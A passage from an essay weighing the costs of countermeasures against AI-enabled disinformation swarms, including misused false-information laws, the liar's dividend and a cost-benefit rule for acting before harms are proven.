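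Those limits are sensible, but an earlier American operation shows how they can fail. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to make Filipinos distrust Chinese vaccines, when few other vaccines were available in the Philippines. Officials justified the operation as a response to Chinese propaganda.

Laws against false information can also be abused. A 2023 study by Gabrielle Lim and Samantha Bradshaw found that 78 countries had passed or amended such laws between 2011 and 2022, many of them vague enough to use against journalists. Similarly, the FATF has acknowledged that governments misuse its standards on terrorist financing to restrict charities. Schroeder and colleagues warn that governments could apply rules against swarms selectively to punish platforms they dislike.

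Countermeasures can harm real movements even when nobody intends it. In July 2018, Facebook removed a page called "Resisters", which it suspected of being part of a covert operation, and the event the page had created to protest against a white nationalist rally in Washington. Five genuine groups were co-hosting the protest, and more than 600 people planned to attend. The organisers complained that Facebook had made a real protest look like a foreign plot. Because a genuine movement can look coordinated, a detector's mistakes will tend to affect whole movements at once rather than scattered individuals.

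Warnings about misinformation can also make people doubt true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These generally reduced belief in both false and true claims.

Because most news is true, a warning about false news can prevent more true beliefs than false ones. Suppose someone reads 100 stories, of which 5 are false, and a warning cuts belief in the false ones from 30 to 20 percent and in the true ones from 70 to 67 percent. On average, the warning prevents half a false belief and nearly three true ones. These figures are invented, and a false belief may do more harm than a true one does good. Still, a campaign that tells everyone to distrust what they see could spread the distrust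 an adversary wants.

Politicians can exploit the same distrust by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested this in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals. Politicians gained support by calling a text report misinformation, but the same claim had little effect against video. The experiments ended before convincing AI video was common, so the claim may become more effective against video.

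In September 2025, Donald Trump said a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already confirmed it was real. He then said that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

The label can also lead people to blame the wrong culprits. Benkler and colleagues concluded that Trump, other Republican leaders and the mass media drove the false claim that postal voting would cause massive fraud in the 2020 US election, and that foreign trolls played a secondary role at most. Schroeder and colleagues likewise call domestic political elites some of the most prolific sources of misleading information, and note that they may not want to restrict tools that help their own campaigns. An intelligence agency that looks for foreign swarms can do nothing about a president's lies, and it would be dangerous for it to try.

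The closure of the American offices suggests that countermeasures can weaken security too. Many voters came to believe that officials were using the fight against foreign propaganda to police domestic speech, and this accusation helped to justify closing offices that also dealt with real covert operations.

### Acting before there is proof

People who favour early action reply that large effects can be proved only after they have occurred. Defences also take years to build. Even if every new camera and phone signed its pictures from tomorrow, unsigned pictures would remain normal for years because people keep old devices for a long time. Waiting also produces evidence only if someone collects it. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data for researchers, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many of them used to track how posts spread. If platforms withhold their data,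 researchers may know no more in five years than they do today.

This is a good argument for some measures but not for all of them. A measure is worth its cost if

p × f × H > C,

where p is the probability that the threat is serious, H is the yearly harm if it is, f is the share of the harm that the measure prevents, and C is the yearly cost, including harm to free speech and privacy. Suppose H is £10 billion. Giving researchers access to platform data might cost £20 million and prevent 5 percent of the harm, so it is worthwhile if p is above 4 percent. Making everyone prove their identity might prevent 20 percent but cost £1 billion, so p would have to be above 50 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how people who disagree about the size of the threat can agree about the first measure while still disagreeing about the second.

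Several other measures pass even at a low p because they have benefits besides countering AI manipulation. Shutting down sellers of fake accounts also reduces fraud. Publishing audited figures for bot traffic, as Schroeder and colleagues propose, protects advertisers from paying for fake viewers. Armies and central banks can sign their statements, and commanders can require a second source before they act on a recording. Companies can report how often their chatbots give wrong answers about voting. None of these measures requires judging which political opinions are acceptable or calling the threat unprecedented.

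Compulsory identity checks, government counter-messaging and offensive operations abroad need much stronger evidence, because they can do serious harm even if the threat turns out to be small. General warnings to distrust online content do less harm, but they should at least identify the sources people can rely on.
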